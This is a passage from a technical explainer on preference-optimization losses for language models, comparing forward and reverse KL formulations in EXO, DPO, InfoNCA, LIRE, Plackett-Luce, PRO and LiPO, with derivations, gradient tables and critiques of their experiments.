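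In *Reward-aware Preference Optimization*, which presents NVIDIA's RPO framework, Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2025) use "backward KL" for a loss with the reward softmax outside the logarithm. *Explicit Preference Optimization* (2025) uses "reverse KL" as another name for DPO, but there the term refers to the penalty $\mathrm{KL}(\pi\|\mu)$ in the objective from which DPO is derived, not to the mismatch between the softmaxes.

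| Where | Name in the paper | Formula | Name used here |
|---|---|---|---|
| Han and colleagues, on DPO | reverse KL | $\sum p\log(p/q)$ | forward KL |
| Han and colleagues, on EXO | forward KL | $\sum q\log(q/p)$ | reverse KL |
| Sun and colleagues | backward KL | $\sum p\log(p/q)$ | forward KL |
| *Explicit Preference Optimization* | reverse KL | $\mathrm{KL}(\pi\|\mu)$, the penalty | neither |

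Checking which distribution is outside the logarithm is a reliable way to identify the direction of the KL divergence. If that distribution is built from rewards or labels, the loss is forward KL.

### What the theorems prove

Two theorems support the analysis in the EXO paper. Theorem 3.2 shows, as already mentioned, that the gradient of EXO's loss tends to that of the full reverse KL as $K$ grows. Theorem 3.3 shows the same for the forward loss and the forward KL. Both hold for any weights $\theta$, so they apply at every step of training.

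The proofs share the same first two steps. Let $\tilde\pi \propto \pi_\theta^{\,b}\mu^{1-b}$ be the tempered policy of the previous section, which is simply the policy when $b = 1$, and let $w(y) = \tilde\pi(y|x)/\mu(y|x)$. Since $w$ is proportional to $(\pi_\theta/\mu)^b$, the policy softmax is $q_i = w(y_i)/\sum_j w(y_j)$. If the candidates are independent draws from $\mu$, the average of $w$ over them tends to

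$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\mu}[w(y)] = \sum_y \mu(y|x)\,\frac{\tilde\pi(y|x)}{\mu(y|x)} = 1.$$

For large $K$ the denominator is therefore close to $K$, and $q_i \approx w(y_i)/K$.

The second step does the same for the rewards. The average of $e^{r/\tau}$ over the candidates tends to $Z_\tau(x)$, the normalizer of the target policy at temperature $\tau$, which is $\pi^*_\tau = \mu e^{r/\tau}/Z_\tau$. So

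$$p_i \approx \frac{e^{r(x,y_i)/\tau}}{K Z_\tau(x)} = \frac{\pi^*_\tau(y_i|x)}{K\mu(y_i|x)}.$$

Put both approximations into the reverse loss. The factors of $K$ and $\mu$ inside the logarithm cancel, which leaves

$$\sum_i q_i\log\frac{q_i}{p_i} \approx \frac{1}{K}\sum_i \frac{\tilde\pi(y_i|x)}{\mu(y_i|x)}\log\frac{\tilde\pi(y_i|x)}{\pi^*_\tau(y_i|x)} \;\longrightarrow\; \mathrm{KL}(\tilde\pi\,\|\,\pi^*_\tau).$$

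The sum averages over draws from $\mu$ with weights $\tilde\pi/\mu$, so its limit is an average over $\tilde\pi$. The forward loss uses the weights $\pi^*_\tau/\mu$, and its limit is $\mathrm{KL}(\pi^*_\tau\|\tilde\pi)$.

Real training only partly meets the assumptions behind each step of the proof. As noted earlier, the candidates must come from the same $\mu$ that appears in the log-ratio. The proof also replaces sums by their limits inside a ratio. For finite $K$, the expected value of a ratio differs from the ratio of the expected values, so the loss over four candidates is a biased estimate of the divergence. Finally, the proof takes the limit before differentiating, which is harmless when rewards and probability ratios are bounded, but the paper does not state this condition.

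The theorems describe the forward KL between the target and the tempered policy $\tilde\pi$. At InfoNCA's default of $b = 0.01$, $\tilde\pi$ is proportional to $\pi_\theta^{0.01}\mu^{0.99}$, so it stays close to the reference model $\mu$ whatever $\pi_\theta$ is. The mean-seeking and mode-seeking descriptions also apply to $\tilde\pi$, so they give little guidance about $\pi_\theta$, the model that answers users.

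Theorem 3.3 also weakens Han and colleagues' objection that DPO's derivation substitutes the policy being trained into a formula that holds only for the optimal policy. With a softmax over many scored candidates, the forward loss doesn't need to assume the policy is optimal, because its gradient is the gradient of a divergence from the target at any $\theta$. The remaining disagreement is about which divergence to minimize.

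### The gradients on four candidates

Whatever happens in the limit, training on four candidates follows the gradient of the four-candidate loss. Let $a_i$ be $b$ times the log-ratio of candidate $i$ and $s_i = r_i/\tau$. Differentiating the two losses with respect to $a_k$ gives

$$\frac{\partial\mathcal{L}_{\text{forward}}}{\partial a_k} = q_k - p_k, \qquad \frac{\partial\mathcal{L}_{\text{reverse}}}{\partial a_k} = q_k\Big[(a_k - s_k) - \sum_j q_j(a_j - s_j)\Big].$$

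A negative gradient for a response means that training raises its log-probability. The forward gradient is the response's share under the policy softmax minus its target share. The reverse gradient is the response's error, $a_k - s_k$, minus the average error under the policy softmax, all multiplied by $q_k$.

At the start of training all $a_i$ are zero, so every $q_i$ is $1/K$ and the reverse gradient reduces to $-(s_k - \bar{s})/K$, where $\bar{s}$ is the average of the $s_i$. Each response therefore moves according to how far its reward lies above or below the average. The table gives both gradients for the four responses from the previous section, at $\tau = 1$ and at $\tau = 0.1$, the value used in the EXO experiments.

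| Reward | Forward, $\tau=1$ | Reverse, $\tau=1$ | Forward, $\tau=0.1$ | Reverse, $\tau=0.1$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | −0.394 | −0.375 | −0.750 | −3.75 |
| 1 | 0.013 | −0.125 | 0.250 | −1.25 |
| 0 | 0.163 | 0.125 | 0.250 | 1.25 |
| −1 | 0.218 | 0.375 | 0.250 | 3.75 |

At $\tau = 1$ the two losses move the second-best response in opposite directions. The reverse loss raises its log-probability because its reward is above average. The forward loss lowers it slightly because its reward softmax of 0.237 is just under the 0.25 it starts with. The forward loss acts most strongly on the best response, while the reverse loss lowers the worst response as strongly as it raises the best.

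The two gradients differ more as the reward temperature falls. At $\tau = 0.1$, the first step on the forward loss raises the top response and lowers the other three equally, even though their rewards differ. The reverse gradient keeps the spacing of the rewards and is ten times larger than at $\tau = 1$.

The forward gradient on any candidate lies between −1 and 1, but the reverse gradient is unbounded and therefore sensitive to outliers. If the worst reward drops from −1 to −10 at $\tau = 1$, as might happen when one sample is garbled, the forward gradient barely changes, to (−0.415, 0.005, 0.160, 0.250). The reverse gradient becomes (−0.94, −0.69, −0.44, 2.06). It now raises three responses, including the mediocre one, because all three score above an average that the one bad sample has lowered. If the score of −10 is a reward-model error, that error dominates the step.

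The factor $q_k$ starts to matter later in training. Suppose the best response has lost nearly all its share, and the policy softmax is 0.001, 0.333, 0.333 and 0.333. The forward gradient on the best response is −0.643, which pushes its share strongly back up. The reverse gradient is −0.008, about 80 times weaker, and the reverse loss mainly raises the second-best response (−0.33) and lowers the worst (0.34). This is mode-seeking over a set of four responses, since the reverse loss does little to recover a good response once its share is close to zero.

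How easily a response's share of the policy softmax falls close to zero depends on $b$. For one of four responses to fall to a share of 0.001 while the other three stay equal, its log-ratio must be about 12 below theirs at $b = 0.5$, which can easily happen, but about 580 below at $b = 0.01$, which is unrealistic. With a small $b$, the policy softmax therefore stays nearly uniform, and the reverse loss keeps moving responses according to their centred error.

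Ji and colleagues write the same reverse gradient as $q_k\,(\log(q_k/p_k) - \mathcal{L}_{\text{reverse}})$ and interpret it as combining a correction to each candidate with the overall gap between the distributions. As a result, a candidate whose share is already right, with $q_k = p_k$, still gets an upward push of $q_k\mathcal{L}_{\text{reverse}}$ as long as the others are wrong, whereas the forward loss gives it no push.

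### Two candidates

With $K = 2$ both softmaxes reduce to a single number each. Let $m = a_1 - a_2$ be the policy's margin between the two responses and $d = (r_1 - r_2)/\tau$ the margin that the rewards call for. Then $q_1 = \sigma(m)$, $p_1 = \sigma(d)$, and the derivatives with respect to $m$ are

$$\text{forward: } \sigma(m) - \sigma(d), \qquad \text{reverse: } \sigma(m)\,\sigma(-m)\,(m - d).$$

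The derivatives of both losses with respect to the margin are negative below $d$, zero at $d$ and positive above it. For any one scored pair, both losses therefore push the margin toward $d$ and differ only in how strongly they push. The direction of the KL can affect the trained model only through the weight each pair gets when the same network must trade off the fit of one pair against another.

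On pairs without scores, $d$ is infinite for DPO and, because EXO smooths its labels, about 6.9 for EXO. The table shows how strongly each loss pushes the margin up.

| Margin $m$ | DPO | EXO, smoothed label |
|---|---|---|
| −5 | 0.993 | 0.079 |
| −2 | 0.881 | 0.935 |
| 0 | 0.500 | 1.727 |
| 2 | 0.119 | 0.515 |
| 5 | 0.007 | 0.013 |
| 9 | 0.0001 | −0.0003 |

EXO's gradient is about 3.5 times as large as DPO's at the start, but this factor probably matters little because both methods were trained with Adam, which rescales gradients by their recent size. Relative to their values at $m = 0$, the two gradients are similar for pairs the policy orders correctly. At a margin of 2, DPO's gradient is 24% of its initial value and EXO's is 30%. The methods differ on pairs the policy orders wrongly. As the margin falls to −5, DPO's gradient doubles, while EXO's drops to 5% of its initial value.

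Whether a loss should focus on badly misordered pairs or largely ignore them depends on why they are misordered. If the labels are right, these pairs are the most informative in the batch. *Preference Optimization via Contrastive Divergence* (Chen, Liu et al., 2025) builds a method on DPO's focus on such pairs. It selects rejected responses to which the policy currently gives a high log-ratio, because these produce the largest gradients. With EXO's pairwise loss, the same selection would stop helping once the margins became very negative. If the labels are annotators' mistakes, it is safer to largely ignore the pairs, as EXO does.

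The pairwise losses also have different optima when labels are noisy. Suppose a share $P$ of people prefer the first response, and each label records one person's choice. The average DPO loss is then smallest at the true log-odds, $m = \log\frac{P}{1-P}$. For EXO's pairwise loss, the average derivative is

$$\sigma(m)\sigma(-m)\big[P(m - 6.9) + (1-P)(m + 6.9)\big] = \sigma(m)\sigma(-m)\big[m - 6.9(2P - 1)\big],$$

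so the optimal margin is $6.9(2P-1)$.

| People who prefer the first response | Optimal margin, DPO | Optimal margin, EXO pairwise |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.41 | 1.38 |
| 73% | 0.99 | 3.18 |
| 90% | 2.20 | 5.53 |

For nearly even pairs, EXO's margins are more than three times too large, which amounts to running it at a total temperature more than three times lower than the setting suggests. A smoothing value near 0.12 instead of 0.001 would correct the margins for these pairs, but not for lopsided ones. *Preference Optimization by Estimating the Ratio of the Data Distribution* (2025) argues more generally that the pairwise version of the f-PO family does not keep the optimum of the original problem, except in special cases.

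Reverse KL averages the log-odds of the labels, and the smoothing value determines the log-odds of a hard label. The EXO paper does not consider this argument for forward KL. EXO recovers the right margin when it has scores, because $d$ then reflects the size of the preference, but forward KL is the sounder choice with raw human choices and no reward model.

It is safer to take the formula for the pairwise reverse loss from the EXO paper. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) repeats the claim that DPO optimizes in the wrong direction, but its pairwise EXO loss swaps the policy and the reference model inside DPO's sigmoid. The result equals $-\log\sigma(-m)$, so minimizing it drives the margin $m$ to minus infinity and trains the model to prefer the rejected response.

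### Expected reward without the entropy term

Expanding the logarithm of $p_i$ splits the reverse loss into parts:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{reverse}} = -\frac{1}{\tau}\sum_i q_i r_i \;-\; H(q) \;+\; \log\sum_j e^{r_j/\tau}, \qquad H(q) = -\sum_i q_i\log q_i.$$

The last term does not depend on the policy. The first is minus the expected reward when one picks a candidate from the policy softmax, and $H(q)$ is the entropy of that softmax, which is largest when all shares are equal. At the start of the four-response example the terms are −0.5, −1.386 and 2.440, which add up to the 0.554 computed earlier. Minimizing the reverse loss therefore maximizes the expected reward over the candidates, with a penalty for concentrating on one of them.

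Without the entropy term, the loss is $-\sum_i q_i r_i$. Its optimum is degenerate because it puts all of $q$ on the best candidate, which requires the log-ratios to grow without limit. The first step of training is the same with or without the entropy term, since the shares are equal at the start and the entropy's gradient is zero there. The two losses differ in later steps, when only the entropy term keeps $q$ from concentrating entirely on the best candidate.

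*LIRE* (listwise reward enhancement; Zhu, Liu and colleagues, 2024) uses a loss of this kind. It scores several responses offline and minimizes the negative expected reward under a softmax over them. Unlike the reverse loss without entropy, its softmax uses $\frac{1}{T}\log\pi_\theta$ with no reference model. It also applies a separate softmax to the rewards before they enter the sum, so that reward models with different scales can share the same settings.

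Applying a softmax to the rewards changes the gradient. If the four shares started equal, raw rewards would give the centred gradient −0.375, −0.125, 0.125 and 0.375. Replacing the rewards with 0.644, 0.237, 0.087 and 0.032 gives −0.098, 0.003, 0.041 and 0.054, which is the forward gradient divided by four. LIRE therefore lowers the share of the second-best response, as InfoNCA does. In practice the shares do not start equal, because without the reference model the softmax favours shorter texts unless $T$ is large.

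For two candidates, the LIRE push is proportional to $q_1q_2(R_1 - R_2)$, where $R$ is the softmaxed reward. The reverse KL push, $q_1q_2(d - m)$, stops when the margin $m$ reaches its target $d$, but the LIRE push has no $-m$ term to stop it. It fades only because $q_1q_2$ shrinks as one response gains most of the probability, so a large temperature $T$, a short training run or both must limit how far the policy moves.

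Zhu and colleagues tested the loss on Alpaca, a 7-billion-parameter model, using pairs from Anthropic's dialogue data and from a summarization dataset. They evaluated each task with the reward model used in training and a second one not used in training. LIRE had the highest average win rate on dialogue, followed by DPO, and the highest scores from both reward models on summarization. The second reward model helps guard against a method that merely exploits the first, although the two may share the same flaws. The results show that a loss with no target policy can compete with DPO over a few passes through the data.

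### EXO's experiments

Ji and colleagues ran their experiments in early 2024 on models that were small even then. In the most controlled experiment, GPT-2 large has to continue the opening of an IMDB film review in a positive tone. The true reward is known because it is defined as the log-odds that a sentiment classifier gives to "positive". They trained with EXO, DPO and PPO, both directly on preference pairs and with a learned reward model, and used $b = \tau = 0.1$ for the softmax losses. For each saved checkpoint, they measured the average true reward and the KL divergence from the reference model over four samples for each of 512 prompts.

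Plotting reward against KL is the right test for a loss of this kind, because any method can gain reward by drifting further from the reference policy. At equal KL, EXO reached higher reward than the alternatives in both settings. Its curve changed little when the number of candidates rose from four to eight. The forward loss improved on pairwise DPO at $K = 4$ but got worse at $K = 8$, which the EXO paper takes as evidence of mean-seeking.

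The gap could also come from hard labels. At $\tau = 0.1$, rewards on a log-odds scale make the reward softmax nearly one-hot, so the forward loss at $K = 8$ raises the probability of one response and lowers that of the other seven, several of which may be good. The reverse loss follows all eight scores in its early steps. A higher reward temperature for the forward loss would have tested this explanation, but the experiment varied $K$ and kept $\tau$ fixed.

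The EXO paper also plots how the trained policies' probabilities compare with the reference model's over 256 samples for single prompts. EXO's policy follows the target closely where the reference model gives high probability, while DPO's policy puts too much probability on texts that are unlikely under the reference model. These plots come from the preference-pair setting, where the two losses differ in smoothing and target margin as well as in the direction of the KL, so the plots cannot isolate the effect of mean-seeking.

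The summarization and dialogue experiments used the same model size, four candidates and recommended settings ($b = 0.5$ and $\tau = 0.1$) as the earlier ablation. The table gives the percentage of comparisons in which each method beat the dataset's human-preferred response, judged separately by the reward model and by GPT-4. Best-of-128 draws 128 responses from the reference model and returns the one the reward model scores highest.

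| Method | Summaries, reward model | Summaries, GPT-4 | Dialogue, reward model | Dialogue, GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO, pairs | 23.7 | 30.5 | 65.1 | 37.0 |
| EXO, pairs | 60.1 | 55.0 | 76.7 | 51.0 |
| PPO | 58.3 | 52.0 | 74.0 | 52.0 |
| Forward loss, $K=4$ | 39.8 | 41.0 | 81.3 | 49.0 |
| EXO, $K=4$ | 76.4 | 64.0 | 87.2 | 60.0 |
| Best-of-128 | 75.8 | 60.0 | 98.2 | 63.0 |

The ablation used only 100 prompts per entry, so the difference between two GPT-4 win rates has a standard error of about seven points. EXO's lead over the forward loss on summaries (64 against 41) is too large to plausibly be chance. Its leads over the forward loss on dialogue (60 against 49) and over PPO on summaries are each about one and a half standard errors, so they could be chance.

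How well a method optimizes its objective evidently matters about as much as which direction of the KL it uses. PPO optimizes KL-penalized reward, which is equivalent to minimizing the reverse KL, so if direction alone explained the results, PPO should perform about as well as EXO and much better than the forward loss. It does beat the forward loss by a wide margin on summaries. On dialogue, however, the forward loss has the higher reward-model win rate (81.3% against 74.0%) and trails PPO by only three points when GPT-4 is the judge.

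The comparison between DPO and EXO is less even than their shared hyperparameters suggest. The experiments searched over ten or more configurations for PPO but gave DPO and EXO identical settings, based on ablations that used only EXO. On pairs, the smoothing value gives EXO a target margin more than three times DPO's when the preference is nearly even, so equal $b$ does not mean equal optimization pressure. The four-candidate rows use $\tau = 0.1$, where the forward loss loses most of the information in the scores. The win-rate tables also lack the KL measurements that made the IMDB experiment convincing, so some of EXO's advantage may come from moving further from the reference model.

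The last experiment used ChatGLM2, a 6-billion-parameter chat model, trained on 83,000 human preference pairs and 49,000 further prompts. EXO beat DPO, PPO and the reference model. Its margin over the nearest competitor was about 10 points with GPT-4 as the judge and 5 points with human judges. The human evaluation used 100 instructions per matchup with three annotators each, and 5 points is about one standard error.

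Ji and colleagues acknowledge a risk of mode-seeking. A policy that concentrates on the target's main peaks relies more on the reward model being right about those peaks. In their experiments, the policy still over-optimized the reward model despite the KL penalty. A mean-seeking policy spreads its probability more widely, which could give some protection when the reward model is poor.

### Later comparisons

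The f-PO family allows intermediate choices, such as the $\alpha$-divergence, which becomes the forward loss as $\alpha$ approaches 1 and the reverse loss as $\alpha$ approaches 0. At $\alpha = 0.5$, the starting gradient on the four responses is −0.362, −0.046, 0.146 and 0.262. A descent step therefore raises the second-best response a little, whereas the forward loss lowers it and the reverse loss raises it almost three times as much.

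Han and colleagues found that the $\alpha$-divergence performed best among the variants they tried. An 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 chat model trained with it won up to 45.3% of comparisons on AlpacaEval 2, a benchmark in which a language model compares answers with those of a strong baseline and the win rate is corrected for length. They trained on pairs with smoothed labels, where the target margins for the same noisy data depend on the divergence. A gain from changing $\alpha$ could therefore come from a change in the strength of optimization.

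Sun and colleagues set up a cleaner test, though without EXO. They treat one large reward model, Nemotron-4-340B-RM, as the standard for a good answer and use it both to label the training data and to score the results. This avoids relying on a benchmark that may not reflect the training signal. In their runs, MT-bench scores fluctuated while the reward model's scores rose steadily. The policies are Llama 3 models with 8 and 70 billion parameters, trained on 120,000 user prompts.

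Their framework treats the log-ratios as predicted rewards and trains them to match the real rewards under some measure of distance. They compare the forward KL between softmaxes with a squared distance that takes each candidate's value relative to the average of the others. In the notation above, the squared distance gives candidate $k$ a gradient proportional to its error minus the average error, which is the reverse KL gradient without the factor $q_k$. If the candidates come from the current policy instead of the reference model, that factor is no longer needed, and the update is a standard RL estimate of the reverse KL gradient, known as RLOO (REINFORCE leave-one-out).

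The online half of the study compares a forward-type softmax loss with a reverse KL method, using the same rewards and four fresh samples per prompt. The numbers are percentage win rates against the reference model.

| Model and prompts | Forward softmax | Squared distance (RLOO) |
|---|---|---|
| 8B, user prompts | 78.6 | 77.9 |
| 8B, AlpacaEval | 77.9 | 74.8 |
| 70B, user prompts | 85.7 | 78.5 |
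| 70B, AlpacaEval | 85.5 | 76.1 |

The forward loss did at least as well as RLOO in every comparison. Its KL from the reference model grew more slowly while its reward rose faster, so it beat RLOO at the objective that RLOO directly optimizes. The 70-billion-parameter results come from a single run each, and RLOO broke down partway through in the published training curves. The authors' explanation is the softmax, which normalizes the rewards within each prompt. The forward loss's bounded gradient fits that explanation, since one extreme score cannot produce an extreme update. Theorem 3.3 does not cover the forward loss when responses are sampled from the current policy, although the loss's zero is still at the target policy. The comparison therefore does not refute the case for reverse KL, but it shows that a loss in the "wrong" direction can still optimize better.

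With fixed responses from the reference model, the forward loss again beat the squared distance, by 69.1% to 63.3% for the 8-billion-parameter model on pairs. Plain DPO, trained only on which response was better, got 70.5%. At 70 billion parameters, DPO beat the forward loss by 81.7% to 78.7%, so using the sizes of the score gaps brought no visible benefit. The offline squared distance lacks the weights $q_k$, so it is a poor substitute for EXO in this setting, and a direct test of the reverse softmax loss would need those weights.

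All these differences shrink when the reward model is learned. Sun and colleagues repeated the online runs with a reward model trained only on the preference pairs, and kept the original judge for evaluation. The 8-billion-parameter models trained with either loss won 57.3% of comparisons, down from about 78%, and the 70-billion-parameter models won about 53%. During training, the learned reward model's scores kept rising while the judge's scores fell.

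## Using rankings instead of scores

The softmax losses described so far need a score for each candidate, but annotators often only rank the candidates. Rankings also take less work to collect, because annotators read the prompt once for several responses (Liu, Qin and colleagues, *LiPO*, 2024). The usual practice is to split each ranking into pairs. For InstructGPT, its 2022 instruction-following model, OpenAI trained on all $K(K-1)/2$ pairs from each ranking of $K$ responses (Tang and Feng, *Beyond Pairwise*, 2025). The Plackett-Luce model instead assigns a probability to the whole ranking.

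### The Plackett-Luce loss

The model treats a ranking as a series of choices. A person picks the best of $K$ responses, with probabilities given by a softmax of the rewards, sets it aside, picks the best of the remaining $K-1$ in the same way, and continues until one is left. If $y_1, \dots, y_K$ run from best to worst, the ranking has probability

$$P(y_1 \succ \dots \succ y_K) = \prod_{k=1}^{K-1} \frac{e^{r(x,y_k)}}{\sum_{j=k}^{K} e^{r(x,y_j)}}.$$

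With two responses, the only factor is $\sigma(r_1 - r_2)$, which is the Bradley-Terry model. For four responses with rewards 2, 1, 0 and −1, the three factors are 0.644, 0.665 and 0.731. The ranking from highest to lowest reward therefore has probability 0.31, and the other 23 rankings share the remaining 0.69.

Suppose a person's impression of each response is its reward plus an independent random error from a standard Gumbel distribution (a skewed bell curve), and the person ranks the responses by impression. The probability that a response ranks first is then its softmax probability. Two responses swap places more often when their rewards are closer, so the frequency of swaps over many rankings indicates the size of the gap between their rewards.

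Rafailov and colleagues turn this into a loss for the policy in an appendix to the DPO paper. They replace each reward by $\beta\log(\pi^*/\mu) + \beta\log Z(x)$, as in the pairwise case. The normalizer appears in the numerator and in every term of the denominator of each factor, so it cancels one factor at a time. With $a_i$ for $b$ times the log-ratio of response $i$, the loss for one ranking is

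$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{PL}} = \sum_{k=1}^{K-1}\Big[\log\sum_{j=k}^{K} e^{a_j} - a_k\Big].$$

```
# order the candidates from best to worst first
a = b * (pol - ref)
loss = 0
for k in 1..K-1:
    loss += logsumexp(a[k..K]) - a[k]
```

This loss has no reward temperature because it doesn't use rewards. If an annotator names only the best three of eight responses, the loop stops after three steps. The DPO paper has no experiments with this loss. *Follow the Winners* (2026) derives the same likelihood by treating reinforcement learning as probabilistic inference. The derivation also produces a KL penalty toward the reference model, which the ranking losses used in search engines lack.

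### Which responses the loss moves

The derivative of the loss with respect to $a_m$ is the sum of the response's softmax shares over the stages where it is still a candidate, minus 1 unless the response is ranked last. At the start of training all $a_i$ are zero, so the shares at the three stages are 1/4, 1/3 and 1/2. The table compares the resulting gradients with those of two simpler losses. One keeps only the first factor, and the other sums DPO's loss over all six pairs.

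| Rank | First factor only | All pairs | Plackett-Luce |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.75 | −1.5 | −0.75 |
| 2 | 0.25 | −0.5 | −0.42 |
| 3 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.08 |
| 4 | 0.25 | 1.5 | 1.08 |

The first factor alone is InfoNCA with a hard label on the best response, so it lowers the other three equally. The full Plackett-Luce loss raises the top two, barely changes the third and lowers the last more strongly than it raises the first. This asymmetry grows with the length of the list, and with eight responses the gradient is −0.875 on the best and 1.72 on the worst. The all-pairs gradient is symmetric, and for equally spaced rewards it is proportional to the gradient of the reverse KL loss at the first step.

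The first factor is the right likelihood when the data identify only the best response and leave the others unranked. Hong, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *STAIF*, use it to train models on instructions with many simultaneous requirements. They write one response that meets every requirement and several negatives that drop or contradict some of them, and they have no reason to rank the negatives. They justify using many negatives with a result from contrastive learning that, for this loss, more negatives tighten a bound on mutual information. That bound assumes the negatives are drawn independently from a fixed background distribution. Theirs answer deliberately altered versions of the same prompt, so the result supports their choice only by analogy.

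### What the loss matches

Suppose the rankings really are random draws from a Plackett-Luce model with rewards $r$. Write $P^*$ for the true distribution over the $K!$ possible rankings and $P_\theta$ for the one implied by the policy's scores $a_i$. The average loss is

$$-\sum_\sigma P^*(\sigma)\log P_\theta(\sigma) = \mathrm{KL}(P^*\|P_\theta) + H(P^*),$$

where $\sigma$ runs over rankings. The entropy $H(P^*)$ does not depend on the policy, so maximum likelihood minimizes a forward KL between distributions over rankings. It is zero when the scores equal the rewards up to a constant. The policy is then $\mu\,e^{r/b}$ after normalization, which is the target policy with total temperature $b$. Rafailov and colleagues prove that each family of rewards differing only by a function of the prompt corresponds to exactly one policy, provided the reference model gives every response a positive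 probability.

The divergence splits into one term per stage. The first term is the forward KL between the reward softmax at $\tau = 1$ and the policy softmax, which is the InfoNCA loss. Each later term is the same loss on the remaining responses, averaged over the responses that might have been removed. For the four-response example, the terms at the start of training are 0.44, 0.35 and 0.18. Drawing rankings from trustworthy rewards gains nothing, because the first term alone has the same optimum and needs no random draws. A single human ranking, however, carries information about all three stages.

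A loss on pairs has the same optimum as well, because under Plackett-Luce any two responses in a ranking follow Bradley-Terry with the same rewards. The losses differ in how well they use a limited number of rankings. Haldar, Xing and Song (2026), in *Divergence based Ranked Preference Alignment for LLMs*, point out that splitting a ranking into pairs treats dependent comparisons as independent, which makes the estimate less efficient.

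In most of the experiments behind these methods, a reward model scores the responses and the trainer sorts them by score. The same responses therefore always come out in the same order, and $P^*$ puts probability 1 on that order. The model being trained cannot match this with finite scores. If its neighbouring scores are equally spaced, the loss on four responses falls as the spacing grows:

| Spacing between neighbouring $a_i$ | Loss |
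|---|---|
| 0 | 3.18 |
| 1 | 1.16 |
| 2 | 0.41 |
| 5 | 0.02 |

The loss approaches zero only as the margins grow without limit, so the learning rate and the number of steps determine where the policy ends up. At $b = 0.05$, the value Liu and colleagues use, a spacing of 5 already puts the log-ratios 100 apart. Sorting also removes the size of the gaps between scores, as hard labels do for pairs. Liu and colleagues object that a list labelled 0.99, 0.50 and 0.01 trains the model exactly as one labelled 0.51, 0.50 and 0.49 does, although the second is close to a three-way tie. Haldar and colleagues discard rankings from the data if neighbouring scores are too close.

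*Distributionally Robust Listwise Preference Optimization* (2026) keeps the sorted ranking but allows that it may be wrong. Its correction compares the recorded ranking with the worst-case ranking, which lists the responses in ascending order of the policy's scores. The loss on the worst-case ranking rises as the margins widen, so the correction discourages them from growing without limit.

### PRO

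*Preference Ranking Optimization for Human Alignment* appeared after the DPO paper and builds its ranking loss from contrastive learning. Song, Yu and colleagues contrast the best response with all the others, drop it, and repeat with those that remain. They noticed afterwards that the product of these terms matches the Plackett-Luce formula.

PRO scores a response by its average log-probability per token, with no reference model. Liu and colleagues list PRO and the Plackett-Luce version of DPO as the same loss, but the two share only a formula and put different scores into it. If rankings were random draws, PRO's ranking term would be smallest when $\frac{1}{|y|}\log\pi_\theta(y|x) = r(x,y) + c(x)$, where $|y|$ is the number of tokens. The total log-probability of a response would then be its length times $r(x,y) + c(x)$, so PRO shares the fluency problem of the other reference-free losses.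 To keep the text fluent, Song and colleagues add a supervised fine-tuning term on the top-ranked response. For rankings of $K$ responses, its weight is $0.05\,(K-1)^2$, which is 0.05 for pairs and 0.8 for rankings of five. Longer rankings would still leave the reference model out of the target, although Song and colleagues expect alignment to become perfect as rankings get longer.

PRO also has a variant that uses reward-model scores. Song and colleagues object that the basic loss penalizes a close runner-up as much as a terrible answer. In the variant, stage $k$ multiplies the score of each lower-ranked response $i$ by the reward gap $g_i = r_k - r_i$, and the winner's score by the largest gap. The gradient on response $i$ is then proportional to $g_i e^{g_i s_i}$, where $s_i$ is its average log-probability. They intend a wider gap to bring a stronger penalty, but average log-probabilities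 are negative, and at $s_i = -1$, $g e^{-g}$ peaks at a gap of 1 and declines beyond it. For rewards 2, 1, 0 and −1, the first stage pushes down the second-best response 2.5 times as hard as the worst. The penalty grows with the gap only when the gaps are small compared with $1/|s_i|$, so anyone using the variant should check the scale of the rewards first. Because the scores have different multipliers, a constant added to every score also no longer cancels.

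### Losses from search engines

Search engines face a similar problem when they order documents for a query. Liu and colleagues treat the prompt as the query, the responses as the documents and $a_i$ as the relevance score. Under this mapping, many existing alignment losses are standard ranking losses. DPO is the pairwise logistic loss on lists of two, and the Plackett-Luce loss is known as ListMLE.

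Their own choice, LiPO-λ, weights each pair in the logistic loss:

$$\mathcal{L}_\lambda = \sum_{\psi_i > \psi_j}\Delta_{ij}\log\big(1 + e^{-(a_i - a_j)}\big), \qquad \Delta_{ij} = \big|2^{\psi_i} - 2^{\psi_j}\big|\cdot\left|\frac{1}{\log(1+\tau_i)} - \frac{1}{\log(1+\tau_j)}\right|.$$

Here $\psi_i$ is a quality label between 0 and 1, and $\tau_i$ (not the reward temperature) is the position of response $i$ when the list is sorted by the current policy's scores. The left factor restores the size of the quality gap. For the two lists above, the difference between best and worst is 0.98 in one and 0.02 in the other, so the near-tie gets about a fiftieth of the weight. The right factor concentrates training on the top of the list. With equal quality gaps, the pair in positions 1 and 2 counts 2.8 times as much as the pair in positions 2 and 3.

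The weights change how fast each margin grows but do not give it a finite optimum, because every term in the sum still falls as its margin widens, however small the gap in quality. LiPO-λ therefore does not minimize a divergence to a target policy. Liu and colleagues build their labels by comparing all pairs among eight responses with a reward model and averaging each response's winning probabilities. Using the individual pairwise probabilities as soft labels in the pairwise loss would make the margins settle at finite values.

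Two of the losses they use for comparison do have finite targets. One is a softmax cross-entropy, which they identify with InfoNCA, although the labels differ. InfoNCA exponentiates the rewards, while this loss divides each $\psi_k$ by the sum of the labels. It is still a forward KL, but its optimum is $\mu\,\psi^{1/b}$, so the effective reward is $\log\psi$. At $b = 0.05$, a label of 0.99 against 0.50 multiplies the odds by about 860,000, and 0.51 against 0.50 multiplies them by 1.5.

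The other is a squared error, $\sum_k(\psi_k - a_k)^2$. Since no label is negative, a perfect fit on every response would require the policy to give each one at least as much probability as the reference model does. Because probabilities sum to one, this is possible only if the policy equals the reference everywhere.

Zhao, Wang and Yin (2025), in *Permutative Preference Alignment from Listwise Ranking of Human Judgments*, go further and train directly on a ranking metric, normalized discounted cumulative gain (NDCG). *Ordinal Preference Optimization* (2024), the first version of their work, sets out the method. NDCG gives a response with label $\psi$ a credit of $2^{\psi}-1$, divides it by $\log_2(1 + \text{position})$, sums over the responses, and divides the sum by the best possible total. With labels of 0.9, 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, swapping the top two responses lowers NDCG from 1 to 0.90,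 while swapping the bottom two lowers it only to 0.99. Even the fully reversed order scores 0.63.

Ranking positions change abruptly when two scores cross, so the metric has no useful gradient. Zhao and colleagues replace the sort with a smooth matrix whose entry $(i,j)$ approximates the probability that response $j$ lands in position $i$. They rescale the matrix so that its rows and columns sum to one, then multiply it by the credits to get the expected credit at each position.

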